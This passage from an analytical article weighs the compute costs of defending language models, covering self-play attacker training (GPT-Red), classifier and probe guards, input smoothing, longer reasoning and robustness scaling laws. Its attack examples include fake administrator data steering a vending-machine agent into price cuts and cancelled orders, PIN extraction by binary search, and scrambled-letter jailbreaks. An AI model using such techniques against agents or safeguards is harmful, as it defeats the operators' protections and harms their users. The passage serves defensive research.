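Training the defenders at the same time can also make the attacker effective against more versions of the defender. In smaller experiments with one attacker and one defender, the attack success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist a trick, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker used crude attempts to override earlier instructions at first and fake notes later. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, whereas an attacker trained against a fixed defender improved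 mainly against that defender.

Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with training against an attacker whose weights stayed fixed. They tried this attacker both with and without the ability to test its attacks first. Self-play also produced the most robust defenders, and did so fastest.

### Asking in sequence

An attacker limited to 100 queries can send 100 unrelated attacks, or it can read each reply before writing the next attack. Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same attacker, a model without the usual training to refuse requests. Both approaches had higher success rates with more queries. For the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it read the replies, and this advantage grew as the number of queries increased.

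For example, a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so a blind guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right. If the attacker can get the defender to reveal whether the PIN is above or below a chosen value, each answer can halve the possibilities, and 14 questions are enough to find it. GPT-Red learned a version of this search and used it to recover the PIN 3207.

With PAIR in 2023, by contrast, many short conversations worked better than a few long ones. Newer models probably make better use of a long history, and GPT-Red's set-up also gives the attacker more information. Wallace and colleagues describe its access as black-box, but it can see the target's private notes and the probability of every token, which outsiders attacking a commercial model usually can't. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

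The number of queries also depends on whether one counts GPT-Red's actions or the defender's runs, because GPT-Red can write a program that sends many attacks at once. In one task, the defender had to report whichever European car brand came first in a message. GPT-Red placed "Audi" in what looked like a database record and "BMW" in a section labelled as the real message, then wrote a script that tried five versions of this layout five times each. Four versions produced the wrong answer, BMW, every time, and the fifth did so once. The script would count as one action by GPT-Red, but the defender ran 25 times.

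### The size of the run

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares the compute with that of the company's largest post-training runs. Wallace and colleagues put the total at roughly what OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and call it the largest documented safety training run. They don't give the number of processor-hours or the price.

If OpenAI trained a new attacker of this size for every new model, it would roughly double the computation for the reinforcement-learning stage. Ten-step adversarial training multiplies the computation for an image classifier's entire training by 11. The relative increase is smaller for GPT-Red because the models are already trained when self-play begins. GPT-Red started with the weights of GPT-5.5, so it could already use language, write code and use tools. OpenAI can also use one attacker on several releases.

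In absolute terms, however, few other organisations could pay for a run of this size. Other developers would also need a model as capable as GPT-5.5 to start from, several robust models to attack, and a large stock of realistic tasks. They can't borrow GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it internal to stop real attackers from using it (Help Net Security, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026). They can still use the method on a smaller scale. Other researchers had published work on self-play between attacking and defending language models since 2023, and Wallace and colleagues say their own work differs mainly in scale.

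### How good an attacker the money bought

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

The gap comes partly from training and partly from access to the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better once it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red had the same access and did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not, and the competition's fixed scenarios give them little chance to do so.

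The team also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent in real use, which Andon Labs has running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack included false data that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. An outside attacker could try the same attack, but would first have to build the simulation or practise on the real machine.

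In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three attempts to steal data from a coding agent in ten tasks. They were about equally good at the easy tasks, but GPT-Red also solved harder ones that GPT-5.5 did not.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI began training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red with GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, it sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on a defender, then trained the new model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept some data sets and all agentic coding tasks out of training.

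The results vary enormously with the test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of cases in which the defence failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attack is in the user's message | 0.05% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Direct injections with fake notes | 4.1% |
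| Attacks, data sets and types of work kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The first figure comes from Help Net Security and the others from Wallace and colleagues. The top and bottom rows would give very different impressions if quoted alone. The bottom row is hard partly because OpenAI chose some of its attacks for their past success. It is also the best evidence about attacks that differ from the training data. Errors in the labels and scoring prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests, so they account for part of the remaining failure.

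GPT-5.6 resists 95.9% of the direct injections with fake notes, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, GPT-5.6 fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

The replayed human attacks are a weak test because people wrote them for older models. The new attacks in the same scenarios are more informative, since GPT-Red could test each one on GPT-5.6 and revise it. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often, because the attacker in the self-play experiments kept finding new attacks after the defender had learned to resist the old ones.

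The Decoder reports that 3.8% of these stronger injections succeed and notes that the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, the probability of at least one success would be 32% over ten attempts and 98% over 100. The real figures are likely to be lower because injections may never succeed in some scenarios. Wallace and colleagues also tested the model without the additional safeguards used in OpenAI's products.

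OpenAI made all of these measurements itself, and nobody outside the company can repeat the main test without GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved" and that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and long conversations. OpenAI had already said in December 2025 that prompt injection against AI browsers might never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

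GPT-Red has since found a type of prompt injection that spreads like a computer worm. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that agents in simulated environments had copied an injection into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against such copying.

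### Repairs without retraining

A blue team that lacks the computing power to train a model can repair the software around it. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set two language-model agents against each other without changing the weights of either. The agents start each round with no memory of the last one, but the repaired system carries over, so the red agent has to find a way past all the earlier repairs.

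In the first experiment, the system was a pharmacy's management software with ten known flaws. The red agent attacked it and wrote a report on each success, with the faulty code and the steps to reproduce the attack. The blue agent used the report to change the code, restarted the software and checked that it still worked. After five rounds, the defence succeeded in 90% of the cases.

Huang and colleagues compared the red–blue pair with a group of cooperating agents that looked for flaws without an opponent. In up to 60% of the cases, that group stopped an attack only by breaking part of the service, such as by deleting an important file. The red–blue pair never did so. It also used 18% fewer tokens (5.1 million compared with 6.25 million). Huang and colleagues think the attack reports saved the blue agent from searching the whole program for the fault.

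The 90% may include flaws that were never repaired, because Huang and colleagues count a defence as successful whenever the attack fails and the service still works, even if the red agent was merely unable to exploit the flaw. Ten flaws in a single program are also too few to show how well the method would work elsewhere.

The second experiment is closer to GPT-Red's task. The red agent wrote jailbreaks for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the blue agent wrote rules for a filter that screened the prompts. After each round, the blue agent studied the jailbreaks that got through and added more general rules. The share of harmful requests the filter stopped rose from zero to 45% over four rounds, with few false alarms on harmless prompts. The average number of attempts per successful jailbreak rose from 1.5 to 11.

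The contest needed more computation as the filter improved. The first round used 2.8 million tokens, at an estimated cost of $1.00, and the fourth used 12.2 million, at $4.31. The four rounds together used 31.5 million tokens and cost about $11, not counting the small target model, which Huang and colleagues priced at zero. The resulting filter still let through 55% of the requests when the attacker could adapt.

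The final filter did far better on prompts from other benchmarks, stopping 99% on one set and 100% on another. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the four rounds of training the rules, because the original filter had already stopped 96% of the first set. Those prompts were also fixed in advance.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeat the results for the pharmacy software and list three more models they used as agents, including GPT-5.2. Several of them also wrote the original paper, and they work at the same laboratory in Shanghai, so this is not an independent replication.

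The repairs also apply more narrowly than OpenAI's. A patch to the pharmacy software protects only that program, and a filter protects a model only where it is installed. GPT-5.6 keeps its resistance in every application that uses it, which spreads the cost of training over all of them.

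## What does it cost to guard a model while it runs?

A guard leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds computation to every request, so the total computation it uses grows with the number of requests. OpenAI did its self-play training once, and GPT-5.6 needs no extra computation per request to benefit from it. Rawat and colleagues write that guards have become the preferred solution for defenders without the resources to retrain, since they work with any model and any application.

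The operator can have a second model check the text, run the same request several times, or let the model reason for longer before it answers. The extra computation for these defenses ranges from about 1% to several times the computation needed without them.

### A second model checks the text

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which two other language models check the main one. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it, and can stop the answer after any token.

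Training starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects written in ordinary language. In the example from Anthropic's 2025 post *Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes prompts and answers for every subject on the list. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and generate new training data.

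The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. During training, it predicts at every token whether the whole answer will be harmful. Late in training, the scoring switches to the highest prediction so far, because in use a single high score ends the answer for good.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a forbidden field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for one. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

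The next version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for both classifiers and had a much longer list of harmless subjects. The guard cut the success rate of automated attacks that asked about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. It added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### Where the 23.7% comes from

Sharma and colleagues estimated the added cost from token prices, not from measured processor time. In a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, the average input was 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607. The input classifier processes the input, and the output classifier processes the answer. At the time, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, and $0.80 per million input tokens for Haiku. At those prices, the main model cost 6.7 cents per exchange and the two classifiers together cost 1.6 cents, or 23.8% as much, which is almost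 exactly the published figure.

About 97% of the guard's cost comes from processing the long inputs, so the surcharge depends heavily on what people use the model for. At the same prices, the surcharge for a 200-token prompt and a 600-token answer is 6.7%. The size of the classifiers matters even more. Classifiers priced like Sonnet, as in the prototype, would have added 89% to the cost of the average exchange.

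The output classifier adds little further computation. On a sample of prompts from the red-teaming exercise, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

Larger classifiers also caught more attacks in Sharma and colleagues' tests, so a developer who simply shrinks the guard to save money loses protection.

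### From 24% to about 1%

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report attacks that got past the original design because each classifier checked only half of the exchange. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one such attack lowered the model's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

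They replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the prompt. This "exchange classifier" was harder to fool but used 50% more computation than the old pair. To reduce this, they put a classifier a third of its size in front of it. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes on about 10% of them, and only the large one can refuse. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user, so that classifier can be small and oversensitive. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the two together use an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units.

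The small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. At each token t, the probe computes

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b.

Here ψₜ is the list of activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. W holds one learned weight for each activation, and b is a constant. A high z means the exchange looks harmful. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, computing z takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights takes about eight billion per token, or 21,000 times as many.

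The probe is difficult to train because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often has a harmless beginning. Cunningham and colleagues average z over 16 tokens to remove isolated spikes, then weight each token's share of the loss:

loss = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ).

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Suppose z̄ₜ is −3 for a token at the start of a harmful exchange and 3 for a token near the end. The later token gets about 400 times the weight (e⁶), so training hardly penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the worst false alarms.

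In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision uses a weighted average of both scores, which works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Customers who reach a model through an interface can't add such a probe because they can't access its activations.

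The table compares the four designs. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| Guard | Cost relative to the old design | Serious breaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
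| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the old guard's compute, not the model's. If the old guard added 23.7% to the model's compute, the new one would add about 0.8%. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports roughly 1% added compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

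The saving is much better established than the gain in robustness. Red teams found 14 serious breaks in the old and final designs combined. If both designs were equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to the final design would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The tests also differed in the models attacked, the questions and the rewards.

### Who pays for a wrongful refusal

A wrongful refusal uses almost no computation, but the user doesn't get an answer and may give up on the product.

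Anthropic compares two different measures when it says that the new system refuses 87% less often than the original (0.05% against 0.38%). The 0.38% was the rise in refusals on 5,000 conversations, about 19 extra refusals, and was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the new guard flagged. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a system of the old design, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

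An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in wrongful refusals on questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe used alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500. That is negligible for the service, but if most of those requests come from a few thousand chemists, the guard could make the model unreliable for their work.

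The rate of wrongful refusals also depends on which subjects are forbidden. When the rules covered other weapons as well as chemical ones, Sharma and colleagues' improved classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. If a company used this method to block many kinds of harm, the wrongful refusals for each would add up, unless the categories overlapped.

### Several copies of the same prompt

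SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on the fragility of jailbreaks such as GCG's suffixes. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. If most answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal, and otherwise the user gets one of the answers that isn't a refusal.

The vote helps when the random changes usually break the attack. As an invented example, suppose a jailbreak has a 30% chance of surviving in each altered copy, independently of the others. With one copy, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. It succeeds in a majority of five copies 16% of the time, and in a majority of 11 copies 8% of the time. But if the attack survives in 70% of the copies, a vote over 11 copies raises its success rate to 92%. A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences, like those PAIR produces, is more likely to survive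 a few misspellings than is a string of tokens that GCG has tuned to one model.

Running five copies takes about five times the computation of running one, an increase of 400%, and running 11 adds 1,000%. The copies can run side by side, so the user waits little longer, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. The altered text can also worsen answers to harmless questions.

Paraphrasing the prompt before the model answers requires only one altered copy of the prompt, but another model has to write it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, cite earlier work in which paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers. According to that work, an attacker may also find a prompt whose paraphrase is the original attack. A related method for images, randomised smoothing, takes a vote over the model's outputs for noisy copies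 of the image.

### Longer reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the operator can let it write more of them. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the extra steps made two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for these tests and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

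In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by 7. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened when the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

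Extra reasoning didn't help when the rules were unclear. Zaremba and colleagues had another language model reword harmful requests up to 25 times, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target model reasoned, often by removing any sign of bad intent. A general answer about privacy tools, for example, can be acceptable and still count as a success for the attacker. They attribute this to a mismatch between the scoring program and the model's rules. That may be right, but an operator still can't resolve an unclear rule by adding computation.

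The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. Attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. This is a useful gain, but an attacker can offset it by making about twice as many attempts.

Results for open models were similarly split. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. As the limit rose, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. They think this is mainly because their prompt told the model to ignore instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave it more chance to apply that rule. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of plainly harmful requests at every limit.

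The benefit can reverse if attackers can read the reasoning, as they can with open models and some commercial ones. If every token has a small chance p of revealing something harmful or secret, the chance of at least one leak in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If p is one in 10,000 (an invented rate), the chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found the same trend in practice. When they checked the reasoning of R1-Qwen-14B for signs that it was following planted instructions, robustness fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret key is exposed as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but a planted instruction may do no harm if the model drops it before acting.

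Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and made it easier to attack. Attacks often succeeded more in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the typical case, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. An operator can watch for unusually short or long reasoning, but raising the token limit doesn't guarantee that the model uses the extra tokens well.

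At $15 per million, 16,000 extra tokens cost 24 cents, which adds about 360% to the 6.7-cent cost of the average Claude exchange in Sharma and colleagues' sample. Not all of this should count as a security cost, because longer reasoning also improves many ordinary answers. An operator can also reserve longer reasoning for risky actions such as sending money.

Reasoning does not replace training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra computation while a model runs helps most when the model is already robust, for example after adversarial training. The paper's explanation is that a model must be able to recognise the parts of an attacked input before it can apply a safety rule to them.

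### Training once or paying on every request

Suppose retraining costs T once, running the unguarded model costs C a month, and a guard adds a share s to that. After m months, the guard has cost s × C × m. Retraining is therefore cheaper when

m > T / (s × C).

The table assumes that retraining costs $20 million and that running the model costs $50 million a month. Both figures are invented. It also assumes that retraining and each guard protect equally well.

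| Guard | Surcharge | Guard's cost per month | Months until retraining is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, then classifier (2026) | 1% | $0.5 million | 40 |
| Input and output classifiers (2025) | 23.7% | $11.9 million | 1.7 |
| 16,000 more reasoning tokens | 360% | $180 million | 0.1 |
| Five copies of each prompt | 400% | $200 million | 0.1 |

If the developer replaces the model after a year, the 2025 guard costs $142 million over the model's life and the 2026 guard costs $6 million. The reduction from 23.7% to 1% reverses the decision. Traffic matters just as much. A developer that spends only $500,000 a month running its model would pay $1.4 million a year for the 2025 guard, far less than the price of retraining.

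The least realistic assumption is that the two defenses protect equally well. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 mainly against prompt injection, while Anthropic's classifiers detect help with weapons, so neither defense could simply replace the other, and a large developer has good reason to pay for both.

### When the attacker adjusts

The break-even example also treats a guard as finished once someone has installed it. A test of a much simpler guard, the perplexity filter, shows the problem with this. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

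perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. For a string of near-random tokens with probabilities of one in 10,000, it is 10,000. The filter rejects any prompt above a chosen limit. It needs one forward pass over the prompt, which can run through a small model, so it costs very little. GCG's suffixes are an easy target. PiF, which swaps individual words, produces sentences that are odd but closer to normal English.

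Lin tested such a filter on Llama-2-13B-Chat, using AdvBench's 520 requests. It cut PiF's success rate from 83.8% to 22.7%, but an adapted version of the attack raised the rate to 55.2%. The filter used the same amount of computation against both versions, while the reduction it achieved fell from 61 percentage points to 29.

The operator could respond by lowering the limit, but the filter might then reject computer code, mixed languages and badly spelled questions. Otherwise, someone has to build a better filter and repeat the tests. Either way, the attacker's adjustment creates a burden that the original overhead didn't include.

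Anthropic's guards are far harder to beat, but they need the same kind of maintenance. In February 2025, the company invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The guard held for five days. By the end, 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours on the attack. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the week, and says that in real use it would monitor for repeated attempts and update them.

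Later versions were also broken. Participants estimated that four universal jailbreaks of the old design took an average of 27 hours each to find. No single attack in the paid programme got full answers from the version with a small and a large classifier, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The one serious break of the final system took 30 hours.

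Somebody has to search for such breaks before attackers do, then write new rules, generate data, retrain the classifiers and check that wrongful refusals haven't risen. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the prototype's bounty programme and $55,000 in prizes for the public test, not counting its own staff or computation.

If upkeep costs U a month, the break-even point becomes

m > T / (s × C + U).

If upkeep, U, is $1 million a month (another invented figure), the 2026 guard costs $1.5 million a month instead of $0.5 million, so retraining becomes cheaper after 13 months instead of 40. A retrained model also needs new rounds of training as attacks change, so U should strictly be the guard's upkeep minus the retrained model's.

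The cost of maintaining a guard depends on how often attackers get past it, and it doesn't shrink for a service with few users. For an organisation that spends $50,000 a month on a model, a 1% surcharge would be $500 a month, too little to hire someone to maintain the guard. A provider can spread the cost of this work over all its customers.

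## As models grow, does the attacker or the defender need more compute?

How much upkeep a defence needs depends on how quickly attackers catch up, which may change as models get larger. Researchers have measured this in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can keep the model fixed and increase the attacker's effort. They can keep the attack fixed and compare how much defence models of different sizes need. Or they can give both sides more compute and see whether attacks succeed more often. The results can favour different sides. For example, a larger model may need a smaller share of its training compute for defence, even though attacks on it succeed more often whenever both sides double their compute.

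### More tries against one model

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that requires almost no skill. A program scrambles the letters of a harmful request, capitalises some at random and changes others. It sends the altered request, has another model judge the answer, and repeats with a new alteration until it gets a harmful answer or has made N tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of 159 requests when each was sent once, unaltered. The program succeeded on 41% of them within 100 tries and on 78% within 10,000.

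Hughes and colleagues fitted the results with a power law:

−log S = a · N^(−b).

Here S is the attack success rate, and a and b are constants that differ between models. The two figures for Claude imply that a is about 3.2 and b about 0.28, which gives a success rate of 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. Going from 100 tries to 1,000 adds 21 percentage points, the next tenfold increase adds 16, and the one after that adds 10. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 tries on text, it predicted success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points. A red team could use a small test to estimate how often an attacker who makes many more tries would succeed, although the forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models.

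The curve flattens because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of success on each try and the other half have a 0.01% chance. After 100 tries each, nearly all of the easy half and 1% of the hard half have succeeded, about 50% overall. After 10,000 tries each, 63% of the hard half have succeeded, which brings the total to 82%. For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. The average across requests shrinks more slowly because the requests that remain are the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the power law from this kind of mixture.

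*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law. Other researchers had seen success rise faster than the formula predicts at very large N, which the paper attributes to the limited number of test requests. That makes sense, because once only the hardest request is left, the average behaves like a single request. The formula is therefore unreliable far beyond the number of tries tested.

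The judge matters even more when an attacker can try thousands of times. Hughes and colleagues read every answer their judge flagged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unaltered requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate was 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review.

A better attack can succeed with far fewer tries. Hughes and colleagues put 100 example exchanges, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, before each request to Claude. This reduced the number of tries needed for 74% success from 6,000 to 274, but it may not have reduced the computation. If an example averages 200 tokens, a request 50 and an answer 300 (all assumed), the 274 long queries take 5.6 million tokens and the 6,000 short ones take 2.1 million. The attack program also alters the examples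 on every try, so the target can't reuse its intermediate results for them.

### What size does for the defender

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes from two families. They used Pythia, an open research family, in sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5, a newer family from Alibaba. They turned most of the models into classifiers that choose between two answers to decide, for example, whether an email is spam or whether two passwords match. Their main attack, GCG, added ten tokens to the end of the input.

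Size alone didn't reliably make the classifiers robust. With film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. With spam, a model of 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one of 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the attack. In each round, their program attacked 200 training examples and added them to a growing pool. It then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered. Within five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total.

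Finding attacks takes about 99% of the defender's compute at the start of training. One GCG step in this experiment tests 128 replacements and computes one set of gradients, which takes about as much computation as 131 forward passes. At first, the defender attacks 200 examples for eight steps each, which takes the equivalent of about 210,000 forward passes, while training on 1,000 examples takes the equivalent of 3,000. The attacks' share grows in later rounds, when each attack runs for up to 64 steps. Howe and colleagues note that training with less compute-intensive attacks on the model's internal numbers might shift the balance towards the defender.

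### When both sides spend more

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If D is the defender's compute and A is the attacker's, their results roughly follow

A = k · D^s,

where k depends on the model. The exponent s was below 1 for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the defender's compute would raise the attacker's requirement by only 41%. An attacker who had also doubled their compute would succeed more often than before.

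The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, because k was higher for larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, large enough models could take more compute to attack than to defend. They describe this as an extrapolation, and none of their models had reached that point.

The exponent also doesn't show which side uses more compute in total, since D covers all of the defender's training and A covers an attack on one input. For example, an attack using 0.0001% (one millionth) of a Pythia spam filter's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Ten such attacks use as much compute as the adversarial training. Attacking a million emails separately would use as much as pretraining, so the attacker has a strong reason to look for a suffix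 that works on many emails.

### A model 100 times larger

Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia data released by Howe and colleagues in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint whose method and decision rule were registered before Canale looked at the outcomes. Canale fixed the attack at 128 GCG steps and measured how much compute each model needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10% and keep it there at the next checkpoint, while staying within two points of its original accuracy on unaltered inputs. The main analysis covers spam filters of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, with two training runs per size.

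All 16 runs reached the target. The defence compute they needed grew as N^0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), where N is now the number of weights. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

Suppose defending a classifier with 10 million weights takes 0.3% of its pretraining compute. All Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so a classifier 100 times larger takes 100 times the pretraining compute. Defending it takes 100^0.60, or about 16, times as much compute as defending the smaller one, so the share falls to about 0.05%. At the two ends of the exponent's interval, defence would take 7 or 36 times as much compute. The larger classifier would need only about a seventh as many training examples.

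The estimated exponent stayed well below 1 when Canale changed the target to 5% or 20%, or weakened the attack to 32 or 64 steps. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, although one was too uncertain to classify.

The main weakness is that the original experiment changed the training procedure with model size. The smallest model had 60 rounds and the largest in this analysis had five, and the attacks on small models strengthened more slowly. Canale thinks this probably inflated the compute figures for small models, which would make compute appear to grow more slowly with size than it does. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but their sizes span too narrow a range to settle the matter. Their exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The exponent also appeared to rise with size, though this trend was not statistically significant.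 If it reached 1, larger models would no longer need a smaller share.

### Both results can be true

Howe and colleagues' result seems to favour the attacker and Canale's seems to favour the defender, but the two comparisons scale compute differently. Every GCG step runs the target model, so the same 128 steps take about 100 times the computation against a model 100 times larger. Canale's comparison therefore raises the attacker's compute by a factor of about 100 and the defender's by only 16. Howe and colleagues keep the model the same and raise both sides' compute by the same factor.

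The table combines the two, again with an invented s of 0.5. One unit is the compute each side uses on the small model. The two studies use different success rates, 10% and 2%, so the example assumes the same pattern holds at both.

| Situation | Defence compute | Attack compute available | Attack compute needed for 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 100 times larger | 16 | 100 | 100 |
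| Same large model, both spend ten times more | 158 | 1,000 | 316 |

In the last row, the attacker has three times the compute needed for 10% success, so the success rate rises above 10%. To bring it back down to 10%, the defender would have to use 100 times the original 16 units instead of ten times.

Which comparison matters depends on how much compute the attacker has. Someone with a single graphics processor can run fewer steps against a larger model and might have to give up. A well-funded attacker can run more steps, and at any given model size, the defender needs more compute to offset each increase than the attacker needs to make it.

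### From spam filters to assistants

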